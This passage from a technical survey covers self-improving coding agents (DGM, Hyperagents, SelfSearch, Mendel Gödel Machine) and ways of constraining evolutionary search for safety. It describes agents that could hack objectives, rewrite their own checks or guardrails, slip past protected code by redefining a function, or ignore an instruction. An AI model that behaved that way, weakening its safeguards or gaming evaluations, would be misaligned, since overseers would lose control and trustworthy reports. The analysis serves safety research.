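The transfer tests gave uneven results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent. The same agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2, even though the search had never used Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the starting agent. When it used either Claude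 model instead of o3-mini, it scored just over one point higher than the starting agent on Polyglot. Zhang's team interpreted the transfer results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot agent's results support that only weakly.

These scores all come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) started its search from a modified version of DGM's initial agent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the underlying model, that agent solved 81.7 per cent of 120 SWE-bench tasks before any evolution. DGM used a different task sample, but the newer model seems to have contributed more than DGM's 80 iterations of editing.

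### Did the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

A rising best score shows that the whole process works, but not how much the edits themselves contributed, because it ignores the edits that went badly. He tested whether the failure o1 diagnosed influenced what the edit repaired.

The test relies on DGM picking the failure at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks, DGM picked one of them to prompt the edit, and the child solved 4 of the 40. If the choice made no difference to which tasks the child solved, the chosen task had a 4 in 40 chance of being among them. Adding up these chances over the 145 eligible edits in the logs gives 16.4 expected repairs of the prompting task, compared with 12 actual repairs.

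Those 145 edits come from six runs, including runs of versions with parts removed. The two main DGM runs supplied 76 of the edits and produced 6 repairs, compared with 9.7 expected. The shortfall could be chance, but the results show no sign of an advantage. The test had about a 96 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, which would roughly double the repair rate, and a 72 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point one.

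One objection is that the prompt asked o1 for general improvements, so nobody should expect a fix for the particular task. He's answer is that an edit that removes the cause of one failure should still repair that failure more often than another failure chosen at random, unless all the failures share the same cause. The proposals suggest that the choice of failure often mattered little. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures from two software projects with the same request, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

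The edits also did little on average. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The mean change over 39 edits was +1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 and a standard error of about 1.2, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits prompted by o1's diagnosis gained 0.33 points on average, and those prompted by the designers' stock goals gained 0.34.

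He then simulated the three SWE-bench runs with edits whose average effect was zero. He took the spread of edit effects, the evaluation noise and the share of working children from the logs, and chose parents using DGM's rules. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Run | Mean change per real edit | Best real score | Best simulated score, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | +1.1 | 50 | 51 (37–65) |
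| Starting agent makes every edit | −0.7 | 39 | 44 (31–59) |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23 | 24 (23–27) |

Selection can therefore produce the whole rise even if the average edit doesn't help. Some edits happen to raise an agent's score by several points, its descendants inherit most of the gain, and the search builds on them. The final agent is still better, so the transfer results don't contradict this account. The ranges for the first two runs also overlap heavily, so the 11-point SWE-bench gap between full DGM and the version with a fixed editor could be due to chance.

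The simulation shows that selection over edits with zero average effect can explain the curve, but so could other mechanisms, such as edits with a small positive average effect. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it reproduces, so the match is not an independent prediction. Edits could also have been useful without being specific, since fixing a weakness behind every failure would help all of them equally, and He's test would not detect that. The logs come from one system with one pair of editing and diagnosing models, and stronger models might make better-aimed edits.

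He's findings fit less well with the idea that better coders made better improvers. In the main SWE-bench run, higher-scoring parents did not produce larger gains, and the mean change per edit fell by 2.1 points every 10 generations. Self-editing did, however, produce working children more often. When agents edited themselves, 49 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, rising from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 in the second. When the starting agent edited every descendant, the share was 33 per cent and fell from 42 to 23. This advantage is limited, because a success rate of 43 per cent can grow by a factor of at most about 2.3 before it reaches 100.

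For safety, the 6 broken tasks matter as much as the 7 repaired ones. An edit that changes so much measured behaviour probably also changes some unmeasured behaviour, and selection does not protect behaviour that is not measured.

A smaller experiment by He shows how this can happen. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered reasoning questions using a short set of instructions, then rewrote the instructions after seeing one failed question with its correct answer. The edits were clearly aimed at the failure, since 14 of 27 fixed the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average.

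Much of the loss came from rewrites that changed a line about the length and format of answers. Versions that rewrote this line lost 26.0 points, compared with 4.9 for versions that kept it. In a second study, He moved the line out of the editable text and the average loss was at most 1 point, though the two studies also differed in other ways. A safety instruction in an editable prompt is just as vulnerable to being rewritten, and a test of reasoning accuracy might never reveal its loss.

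The second study also suggests that self-editing helps most when the starting agent has a flaw to fix. It planted a bad rule, which told the model to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten, and compared two eight-step editing loops with GEPA, the prompt optimiser. All three removed the rule and gained between 13.3 and 14.5 points on questions held back from the search. Without a planted rule, the average change for each method was between −0.3 and +0.6 points. DGM's starting agent had a comparable flaw in its crude editing tool, so part of its early progress may have come from repairing a scaffold that its designers had deliberately kept simple.

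### Choosing better parents and giving the editor more evidence

DGM judges a parent mainly by its own score, but a good coding agent can have poor children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges a parent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give its rule for choosing which agent to edit next. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

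Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The successes and failures are totals over all task attempts in the clade, and κ controls how much the draws vary around their average.

Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 8 of 40. Its clade has 14 successes and 36 failures, so its draws average 15/52, or 0.29. Agent B solved 4 of 10, but its descendants solved 26 of 40. Its clade has 30 successes and 20 failures, so its draws average 31/52, or 0.60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B, even though A itself solved more tasks. It also allocates tests differently from DGM, running one task at a time and giving promising agents more of the budget.

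The rule would equally favour an ancestor whose descendants had taken to objective hacking, since real and hacked successes enter the same total.

In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu's team kept the clade rule but changed the information the editor uses. DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine base each edit on a single attempt at a single task. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two operators that use records already in the archive. In the first, the editor compares one agent's attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring weakness. In the second, it compares two agents' attempts at the same task and uses the successful attempt to improve the agent that failed.

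Comparing failed tasks could help an editor find the fault. Suppose a task needs four parts of the scaffold to work, and one of them is faulty. With only that failure to go on, an editor has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the faulty part. If a second failed task depends on the same faulty part and shares only one other part with the first task, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu's team prove a general version of this, assuming that the two failures share a fault. In their simulations, the advantage disappears when comparison doesn't improve the editor's chance of finding the fault.

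In the tests, both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and each was allowed 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The last two rows of the table show agents that evolved on Polyglot and were then tested on an unfamiliar benchmark. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
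| Polyglot subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The SWE-bench Verified subset has 60 tasks, so the 5-point lead there amounts to three tasks. The Polyglot lead is much larger, and the agent evolved on Polyglot also did better on both unfamiliar benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs they could report. Without the comparison between agents, the system's Polyglot score fell to 74.6 per cent, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9, even though the system still had an operator that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks. Either the two new operators depend on each other, or scores vary by several points from run to run.

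Applying He's test would help here, because the final scores alone aren't enough to distinguish better diagnosis from a luckier search. If comparison improves diagnosis, the edits should repair the failures that prompted them more often than they repair the agent's other failures.

The operator that compares agents is a kind of crossover in which the failing agent reads a record of the other's behaviour and writes its own version of whatever helped, rather than splicing in the other's code. The archive tree lists the child only under the failing agent, so anyone tracing an unsafe behaviour back through an agent's ancestors would also need to know which other agents those ancestors had learned from.

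### An editable improver

DGM's diagnosis step is written by hand for coding and never changes. Its central assumption, that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, holds only for coding and not for tasks such as reviewing papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also led by Jenny Zhang, addresses both problems by making the improver part of the program that evolves.

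A hyperagent combines a task agent, which performs tasks, with a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. In each iteration, the meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left, then chooses what to change. The archive works much as it does in DGM. In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and the evaluation procedure stay fixed.

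Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, similar to DGM's result, without using a diagnosis step designed for coding. The researchers also evolved agents on two other tasks in the same run: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move.

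| Method | Paper decisions, accuracy | Robot rewards, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM customised by hand for each job | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the version with a fixed meta agent by statistically significant margins. Their lead over the hand-customised DGM was not significant, so the results are stronger evidence that an editable meta agent can replace hand customisation than that it can outperform it.

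The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it did not put its answers in the required format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right, so learning the format could account for much of the rise to 0.71.

The transfer experiment is the most direct evidence that any of these systems improved its ability to improve. Zhang's team took meta agents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave each 50 iterations to produce a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved meta agents raised the score by 0.63, while the original meta agent raised it by 0.00, with a confidence interval up to 0.13. Transferring only the meta agent raised it by 0.62, and transferring only the task agent raised it by 0.10. Meta agents from the hand-customised DGM produced no gain.

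The useful changes included a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory file for lessons learned. In one note, the meta agent recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers. The next edit added explicit criteria for rejecting papers. Such notes give human overseers a record of why the program changed, as long as the meta agent keeps writing them honestly.

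In the mathematics test, too, the agents started from zero because of the answer format, so part of what transferred may be skill at setting up a new task. A longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep evolving for 200 iterations, is consistent with this. Those with earlier experience improved faster at first, but they ended at 0.64 and those starting fresh at 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant.

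### Search without a task score

SelfSearch removes benchmark scores from the search. In each generation, an agent reads records of earlier self-editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls, code changes and results of any checks. It then edits a copy of itself, and the copy carries out the next session. Each lineage continues from its latest agent, without selection.

Yang's team ran two lineages in parallel for ten generations. They instructed one to fix limits in its abilities and the other to get better at changing its approach when something failed. Both could read the two records from the previous generation. A stronger model did the editing, and a cheaper one from the same family performed the benchmark tasks. The agents faced these tasks only after the search had ended.

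| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna: start | After, two lineages | DeepSeek V4 Flash: start | After, two lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5, 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7, 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0, 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7, 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1, 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0, 71.9 |

The average of the two lineages improved in all six comparisons, although one lineage got worse on SWE-bench Multilingual. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, about half as much as two searches that Yang and colleagues guided with benchmark scores, and its agents did about as well as the agents from those searches.

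Ten generations of SelfSearch without selection gained 5 points on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, though only 1.25 on average with GPT. DGM's run without an archive also built on every working edit whatever its score, but gained at most about 3 points in 80 iterations. Newer models may write edits that help more often than they hurt, which would weaken He's zero-mean account for current systems. SelfSearch and DGM differ in too many ways to establish this, and the SelfSearch results come from only one search per pair of models.

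The records and the agent's ability to change its editor also seem to help. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, the full method averaged 86.7 per cent, and the average fell to 83.8 when Yang's team removed either one. With GPT, the full method averaged 76.2 and the two reduced versions 74.2 and 74.6, below the starting agent's 75.0. The differences between the full method and the reduced versions amount to two to four tasks out of 120.

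In the GPT search, both lineages soon added text replacement and line-range viewing, as DGM had. From the sixth generation on, most changes added tools for reading and filtering records of the agents' own editing sessions. Without an outside task, the search adapted the agents to the work they were doing, which was self-modification.

SelfSearch does not use benchmarks to decide which agents continue, so an agent cannot improve its chances by gaming one. But the search also has no score that would penalise an agent for losing a safe habit. The only tests during the search are the agent's own checks, which it can rewrite, so any safety requirement would have to come from outside the agent.

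### Why none of this shows unbounded acceleration

For self-improvement to accelerate, each round has to make the next round's gains larger or easier to achieve, and the effect has to persist. In the Hyperagents transfer test, a later improver did better than an early one, but comparing two improvers can't show whether the gains are growing. Testing that would require giving improvers from several stages of one run the same starting agent and budget, then checking whether the improvement from one stage to the next keeps increasing.

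The other systems provide even less evidence on this question. In DGM, the average gain per edit shrank over the run. The Mendel Gödel Machine's comparison stops at 24 edits, and SelfSearch ran for ten generations. Zhang's team state that their Hyperagents results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

All five systems also keep the underlying model frozen. Better tools and instructions can bring out more of what the model can do, but the system is still limited by how well the model understands the code and writes the edits. Zhang and Hu's team suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts and so update the model. That would remove this limit, but each variant would need much more compute.

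Slowing gains don't rule out acceleration either. An agent that solves 93 per cent of a benchmark has almost no room to show further progress, however good its improver has become. Measuring acceleration would require tasks that stay difficult as the agents improve, but most of these experiments used fixed sets of 50 to 200 tasks.

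## Restricting what a mutation can produce

A search can enforce a safety constraint by using a variation operator that can only produce permitted programs. In the valve example, suppose every program must have the form min(E, 10), and mutation and crossover may change only the expression E. The capped child min(x+x·x, 10), whose error is 2, has this form. It returns 10 even at x = 4, which the tests don't cover.

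This guarantee holds because min(E, 10) is at most 10 whatever number E returns. If the starting programs have this form and every permitted change preserves it, all their descendants have it too, regardless of what the fitness function rewards. An engineer has to show only once for each operator that it preserves the form, and doesn't have to check every child.

The guarantee no longer holds if the operator can also change the outer min. The tree for min(x+x·x, 10) has seven nodes where subtree mutation can make a replacement. Replacing the root can remove the min, and replacing the leaf 10 can put a larger number there. Either change can lower the error from 2 to 0, so selection would favour it.

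Even if mutations can't change the min, it enforces only the upper limit that the engineer wrote. If the language included subtraction, the output could fall far below zero. The cap also hides some of E's faults from the evaluator. An E that returns 1,000 at x = 3 scores the same as one that returns 12, because the program outputs 10 either way. Anyone who later reused E without the cap could get a much worse program than the one that was scored.

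### Types and grammars

Researchers first restricted variation mainly to avoid wasted search. Janikow's *A methodology for processing problem constraints in genetic programming* (1996) describes the problem as searching through redundant or invalid solutions. David Montana's *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (1995) gave one remedy, in which each function declares the types of its inputs and output, and a variation operator may place a subtree only where its output type fits.

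Types can also express the valve limit. Suppose the language has two types of number, raw and capped. The leaves x and 1 are raw, and + and · each combine two raw numbers into a raw number. The function cap computes min(·, 10) and is the only function that returns a capped number. The whole program must return a capped number. Crossover can then swap a raw subtree for another raw subtree, or a capped one for another capped one, and every legal program will still have cap at its root.

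The guarantee depends on every function in the language having its result labelled correctly. If an engineer added a version of + that took two capped numbers and labelled their sum capped, 10 + 10 would pass the type check and set the valve to 20.

Grammar-guided genetic programming does the same job with rewriting rules. A grammar for the valve could be:

program → min(E, 10)

E → E+E (rule 0), E·E (rule 1), x (rule 2) or 1 (rule 3)

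*Benchmarking Representations of Individuals in Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (Ingelse, Espada and Fonseca, 2022) distinguishes two popular versions of grammar-guided genetic programming. Context-free-grammar genetic programming stores each program as the tree of grammar rules that produced it, and consults the grammar whenever it builds or alters that tree. Grammatical evolution stores a list of numbers and uses the grammar to translate the list into a program.

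In the list 8, 2, 5, 6, 10, each number's remainder after division by 4 determines which rule replaces the leftmost remaining E. The 8 leaves 0, which turns E into E+E. The 2 leaves 2, which turns the first E into x, and the 5 leaves 1, which turns the other E into E·E. The 6 and the 10 both leave 2, so the last two E's become x. The result is min(x+x·x, 10).

Any list that produces a complete program produces a capped one, but a legal child may not resemble its parent. Changing the 8 to 9 gives min(x·(x·x), 10), while changing it to 10 gives min(x, 10) and leaves the other four numbers unused. Ingelse's team lists several advantages of storing trees, including that the search can evaluate them directly, but calls for more performance comparisons.

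A grammar can be expressed using types. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023), which evolves methods for solving large systems of equations, treats each grammar symbol as a separate type. This allowed a grammar to run in DEAP, a software library that supports types but not grammars.

A type can even express part of a behavioural rule, such as a requirement that an agent ask before it deletes files. The delete function could require an approval value, which only the function that asks the user can return. A correctly typed program could then call the delete function only after asking. It could still ask a misleading question, or use the approval for one file to delete another unless the value names the file. The rule also fails if the agent can delete files without the delete function, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent could by running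 shell commands.

*GAE* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a mutation operator that learns. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses each mutation from a fixed list. Each entry specifies a type of mutation, the part of the program to change and an argument. Training changes how often the agent picks each entry but can't add new entries. To use such a list for safety, an engineer would have to show that every entry preserves the constraint.

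### Repairing forbidden children

A repair operator corrects a forbidden child after mutation produces it. For the valve, it could turn x+x·x into min(x+x·x, 10). Repair is easy when the rule implies a correction. If a program's spending shares add up to more than its budget, for example, the operator can scale them all down.

Designers also have to decide whether the archive stores the repaired child or the original. If it stores the repaired child, later generations inherit the correction unless another mutation removes it. If the search scores the repaired child but stores the original, the archive fills with programs that are safe only when repaired before each use.

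Many violations have no standard correction. If an agent leaks private data, the fault could be in its prompt, its memory or any of its tools. A language model can attempt a repair. Gurkan and colleagues had their model do this by returning its invalid programs with the reason for rejection. The repair might fail or fix only the reported case, so the repaired program needs the same checks as any other child.

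### Protected regions of code

In larger programs, engineers often restrict the search by marking which parts it may edit. In AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov and colleagues, users place a pair of comments around each editable block. The remaining code forms a skeleton that connects the evolved pieces and lets the evaluator call them. Their example is a file for training an image classifier. The network and its training settings are inside editable blocks, and the function that measures accuracy is outside them.

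AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the code outside the editable blocks as immutable. The service rejects files with nested or unpaired markers. By default, the language model receives only the editable block, but users can also let it read the surrounding code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the evaluator runs on the user's machines and sends only results back to AlphaEvolve. Google's service therefore doesn't need write access to the evaluator, although the evolved programs run alongside it.

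Protecting the text of a program does not fully protect its behaviour. Suppose a Python file has a protected line that returns min(E(x), 10), and an editable block in the same file defines E. The block could also define a new function called min that returns its first input. Python would then use the new function in the protected line, and the output would no longer be capped at 10, even though the protected text had not changed.

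Google Cloud advises users to inspect each program's structure before running it, and to reject operations such as eval, exec, getattr and setattr. These let a program run text as code, or read and change parts of itself by name. A filter for those four operations would miss the new min, because defining an ordinary function uses none of them. It would be safer to run E in an isolated process that can only return a number, and apply the cap outside that process.

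A small editable region can still have a large effect. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to improve the instructions for a language model that judges other agents. The markers limited evolution to two pieces of text, a scoring rubric and some additional guidance. The judge uses both to decide what to accept, so changing a few words could make it more lenient. The fitness function tested each version on 15 recorded agent runs, so a version could easily be lenient in ways those runs do not reveal.

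*EvoCodeBench* (2026) sets a tighter restriction. Its self-evolving agent can revise only its solution to the current programming problem, and only a fixed number of times. The restriction makes language models easier to compare and also prevents the agent from changing its own tools or instructions.

Freezing a safeguard prevents the search from improving it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that evolves the scaffold of a coding agent, including the code that checks shell commands. In the eighth iteration, the evolving agent turned warnings about deleting protected output outside the temporary folder and resetting protected directories into blocks. But a later edit could use the same write access to weaken those blocks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that any guardrail or permission check inside the editable architecture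 becomes a target for optimisation.

A possible compromise is to store the blocks as a list of forbidden commands, and let the search add entries but not remove them. A program outside the agent can enforce this by comparing the list before and after each edit. If the safeguard is ordinary code, as it was in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, it's much harder to tell whether an edit has made it stricter.

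### Instructions to the mutating model

Some searches state their restrictions only in the prompt. The mutation prompt in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to rewrite exactly one major mechanism of an algorithm and not to redesign exploration, the part that makes a learning agent try new actions. The prompt also forbids reproducing any known training formula.

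A language model can fail to follow its instructions, as an agent in one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did with an instruction about markers. Even rare failures matter in a long search. Google Cloud allows up to 100,000 programs in one AlphaEvolve experiment, so a model that followed an instruction 99.9 per cent of the time would still produce about 100 violations in a run of that length. Selection would then favour any violations that raised the score.

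Some requests are easy to turn into constraints. For example, the engineer can move the exploration code outside the editable region so the model cannot rewrite it. The ban on known training formulas is harder to turn into a constraint, because a text search would catch an exact copy of a formula but not a rearranged version that computes the same result.

### Rice's theorem

Better checking can help only up to a mathematical limit. Most general-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, given enough time and memory. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

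In the valve example, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever outputs a number above 10. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then returns 11. The new program outputs a number above 10 exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

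Useful checks are still possible despite the theorem. A checker may return "unknown", and an admission gate can reject every program that gets this result, though it will also reject some safe ones. Formal verification can also prove that particular programs are safe. A restricted language can make the question easy to decide. For example, programs built only from x, 1, + and · always finish, and their outputs never fall as x rises from 0, so a single run at the largest permitted input shows whether such a program stays within the limit.

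The form min(E, 10) avoids the problem in another way, because the bound holds without any analysis of E. If E never finishes, the program never returns a number above 10, but it also never sets the valve, which may be dangerous.

### The cost of a narrow search

Restrictions can reduce performance more than the safety rule requires. Suppose the valve's grammar allowed only addition and at most three leaves. Outputs would stay at or below 9 on the four test inputs. But the best program, x+x+x, would have an error of 4, compared with 2 for the best capped program. It would also return 12 at x = 4, so this narrower search gives a weaker guarantee as well as a worse result.

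In code, a narrow editable region can rule out changes that have to happen together. In Novikov and colleagues' image classifier example, a language model enlarges the network and changes its optimiser in one edit. If only the network were editable, the search could never try that combination. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, the company has tested the commercial tool on one code location at a time and has not yet validated evolving several blocks together.

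Restrictions are easiest to justify when they closely follow the safety rule, as the cap does. Rules about file access or permitted commands can sometimes be written as restrictions of this kind. Honesty and refusing harmful requests have no obvious grammar, because the same sentence can be honest or misleading depending on the situation.

### Gentler mutations for neural networks

Grammars and protected regions offer little help with a neural network's weights, since any list of numbers of the right length is a valid network. Researchers have instead tried to control how much a mutation changes the network's outputs. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to evolving deep networks, where random changes to thousands of weights usually destroy what the network has learned.

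The method records the inputs that the parent receives during its evaluation, then estimates how strongly each weight affects the outputs on those inputs. The sensitivity s of a weight w is

s = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) · Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w| )² )

where xᵢ is one of I recorded inputs, yₖ is the network's k-th output, and ∂yₖ/∂w is the rate at which that output changes with the weight. The operator draws random noise δ for each weight and divides it by the weight's sensitivity:

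δ′ = δ / s

For example, a tiny network might compute y = a·b·x, with a = 0.1, b = 10 and a single recorded input, x = 1. Its output is 1. The sensitivity of a is 10 and that of b is 0.1. Adding noise of 0.05 to both weights changes the output to 0.15 × 10.05, or about 1.51, and almost all of the change comes from a. Dividing the noise by each weight's sensitivity reduces it to 0.005 for a and raises it to 0.5 for b. The output is then 0.105 × 10.5, or about 1.10, and both weights contribute about equally to the change.

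Shrinking all the noise would also limit the change, but b would then hardly matter. Lehman's team tested this by rescaling the whole mutation until the outputs changed by a chosen amount, and found it less effective overall. They also tried two other ways of estimating sensitivity. The summed version leaves out the absolute values, so it takes less computation, but positive and negative effects can cancel. The second-order version measures how quickly the difference between the parent's and child's outputs grows.

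Mutation strength was tuned separately for each of these methods and for the plain random noise they were compared with, so smaller steps alone do not explain the gains.

| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones in a 4-bit sequence | About 1,300 weights, with memory | All three gradient versions were faster than plain noise |
| Steering a robot through a maze | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 weights | Only the absolute-value version solved all 20 runs; the summed version did no better than plain noise |
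| The same maze with larger networks | 32 to 101 layers, up to about a million weights | The summed version solved more runs than plain noise or the second-order version |
| Maze seen from above, as pixels | 25,805 weights, with memory | The summed and second-order versions solved it consistently and needed fewer evaluations |
| Maze seen in first person, as pixels | 20,573 weights, with memory | The summed and second-order versions solved more of 30 runs |

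The results support using gradient information, but no version was best throughout. In the sequence task, the researchers also mutated finished networks 50 times each with every method. Gradient-based mutations preserved more of the performance, even in networks that had evolved with plain noise. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later adopted the summed version and found that the children it produced behaved much like their parents, while plain noise produced very different behaviour despite changing only a fraction of the weights.

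"Safe" here means "not disruptive". The formula contains no measure of harm, so a dangerous parent will probably produce children that are dangerous in much the same way.

The method also limits changes only on the recorded inputs. Suppose one weight matters only when a pressure alarm sounds, and no alarm sounded during the parent's evaluation. The weight's measured sensitivity s would be zero, and δ/s grows without limit as s approaches zero. The child could behave normally on every recorded input but respond to an alarm completely differently from its parent. Setting a minimum value for s and including emergencies among the recorded inputs both reduce this danger.

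### Mutations based on unsafe states

*Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) adapted the method to reduce harm. Its simulated robots receive a reward for reaching targets and a separate penalty for unsafe events such as collisions. While an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the robot's network, the system stores the states in which the robot received a penalty.

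Every so often, it draws a batch of these unsafe states and calculates each weight's sensitivity on them:

ω = (1/K) · Σₖ (1/I) · Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w|

Here K is the number of outputs, and the xᵢ are now unsafe states. The system raises any very small ω to a minimum value, then makes several mutated copies of the network by adding random noise divided by ω. It tests the copies and keeps those with at least as much reward as the current network and no more cost. It then compares these with the current network and chooses whichever has the fewest estimated violations of three written rules, one of which is to turn or back away from a hazard directly ahead.

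The mutation formula doesn't favour safer actions, although Marchesini's team describes the mutations as biased towards safer behaviour. The noise is random, and dividing by ω evens out how much each weight changes the robot's actions in the unsafe states. The preference for lower cost comes from selection.

The choice of states seems to matter. With plain noise, or with sensitivities calculated on arbitrary states, the method had lower reward and higher cost than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it was built on. This is surprising because the method keeps the current network when no copy is better, so the researchers argue that it should match PPO in the worst case. One possible explanation is that some copies passed the selection tests by luck.

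Over ten runs per task in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems, the full method earned about as much reward as PPO with far fewer safety violations, and added only about 4 per cent to the training time. Its final level of violations was similar to that of Lagrangian PPO, which adds an adjustable penalty to keep violations below a limit. But Lagrangian PPO often learned to stand still or move in circles, which avoided collisions but did not complete the task.

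Marchesini and Amato (2022), in *Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the mutations without the three written rules. On a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, their method earned about as much reward as two constrained algorithms, with significantly lower cost. Lagrangian PPO stayed within its cost limit but never learned to walk. In a second task, steering a simulated wheeled robot around obstacles, plain PPO earned more reward than their method but had a higher cost.

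None of this guarantees that a mutated network will avoid collisions, and the system has no unsafe states to use until the robot has had some collisions. Marchesini and colleagues assume access to a simulator, where those collisions do no damage.

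## Scoring safety alongside performance

Many safety rules can't be expressed through a grammar or protected region. A search can still measure how badly each variant breaks such a rule and use that measurement when selecting parents, as Marchesini's team did with collisions.

The usual measurement is total constraint violation. An engineer writes each constraint i as a quantity gᵢ(x) that must not be above zero for variant x. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, give the standard definition:

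vᵢ(x) = max(gᵢ(x), 0)

V(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x)

In the valve example, the program x·x stays 1 below the limit. Its violation counts as 0 rather than −1, so a margin on one constraint can't cancel a violation of another.

Suppose a search has produced five versions of a coding agent. Performance P is the share of tasks an agent solves. Violation V is the share of tests in which the agent takes a forbidden action, and the limit on V is zero. The table also shows the score P − w·V for three values of the penalty weight w.

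| Variant | P | V | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.62** |
| B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.10 | **0.71** | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

### Penalties

The weight w in a penalty function is the number of performance points needed to offset one point of violation. B scores 8 points higher than A on performance and 2 points higher on violation, a gain of 4 per point of violation. C scores 11 points higher than B on performance and 8 points higher on violation, a gain of about 1.4 per point. The search therefore prefers C when w is below about 1.4, B when it is between about 1.4 and 4, and A when it is above 4.

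The right penalty weight is hard to know in advance, as it was for the valve, so researchers have tried to avoid fixing it before the run. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) describes dynamic penalties that grow during the run, adaptive penalties that respond to feedback from the search, and a method that evolves the weights in a second population. These methods may find better solutions to an engineering problem, but when the constraint is a safety rule, they let the search set the penalty for breaking it. A search with dynamic penalties can also end on a solution that violates the constraints.

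The death penalty discards every infeasible variant, which here would leave A and D. According to Rahimi's team, this wastes many evaluations and often fails, because the search uses no information from the discarded variants. If every starting variant breaks the rule, none are left to build on.

### Feasibility rules and tolerances

Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a stricter method in 2000 that needs no weight. It compares variants two at a time:

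1. If both are feasible, the one with better performance wins.
2. If only one is feasible, it wins.
3. If neither is feasible, the one with the smaller violation wins.

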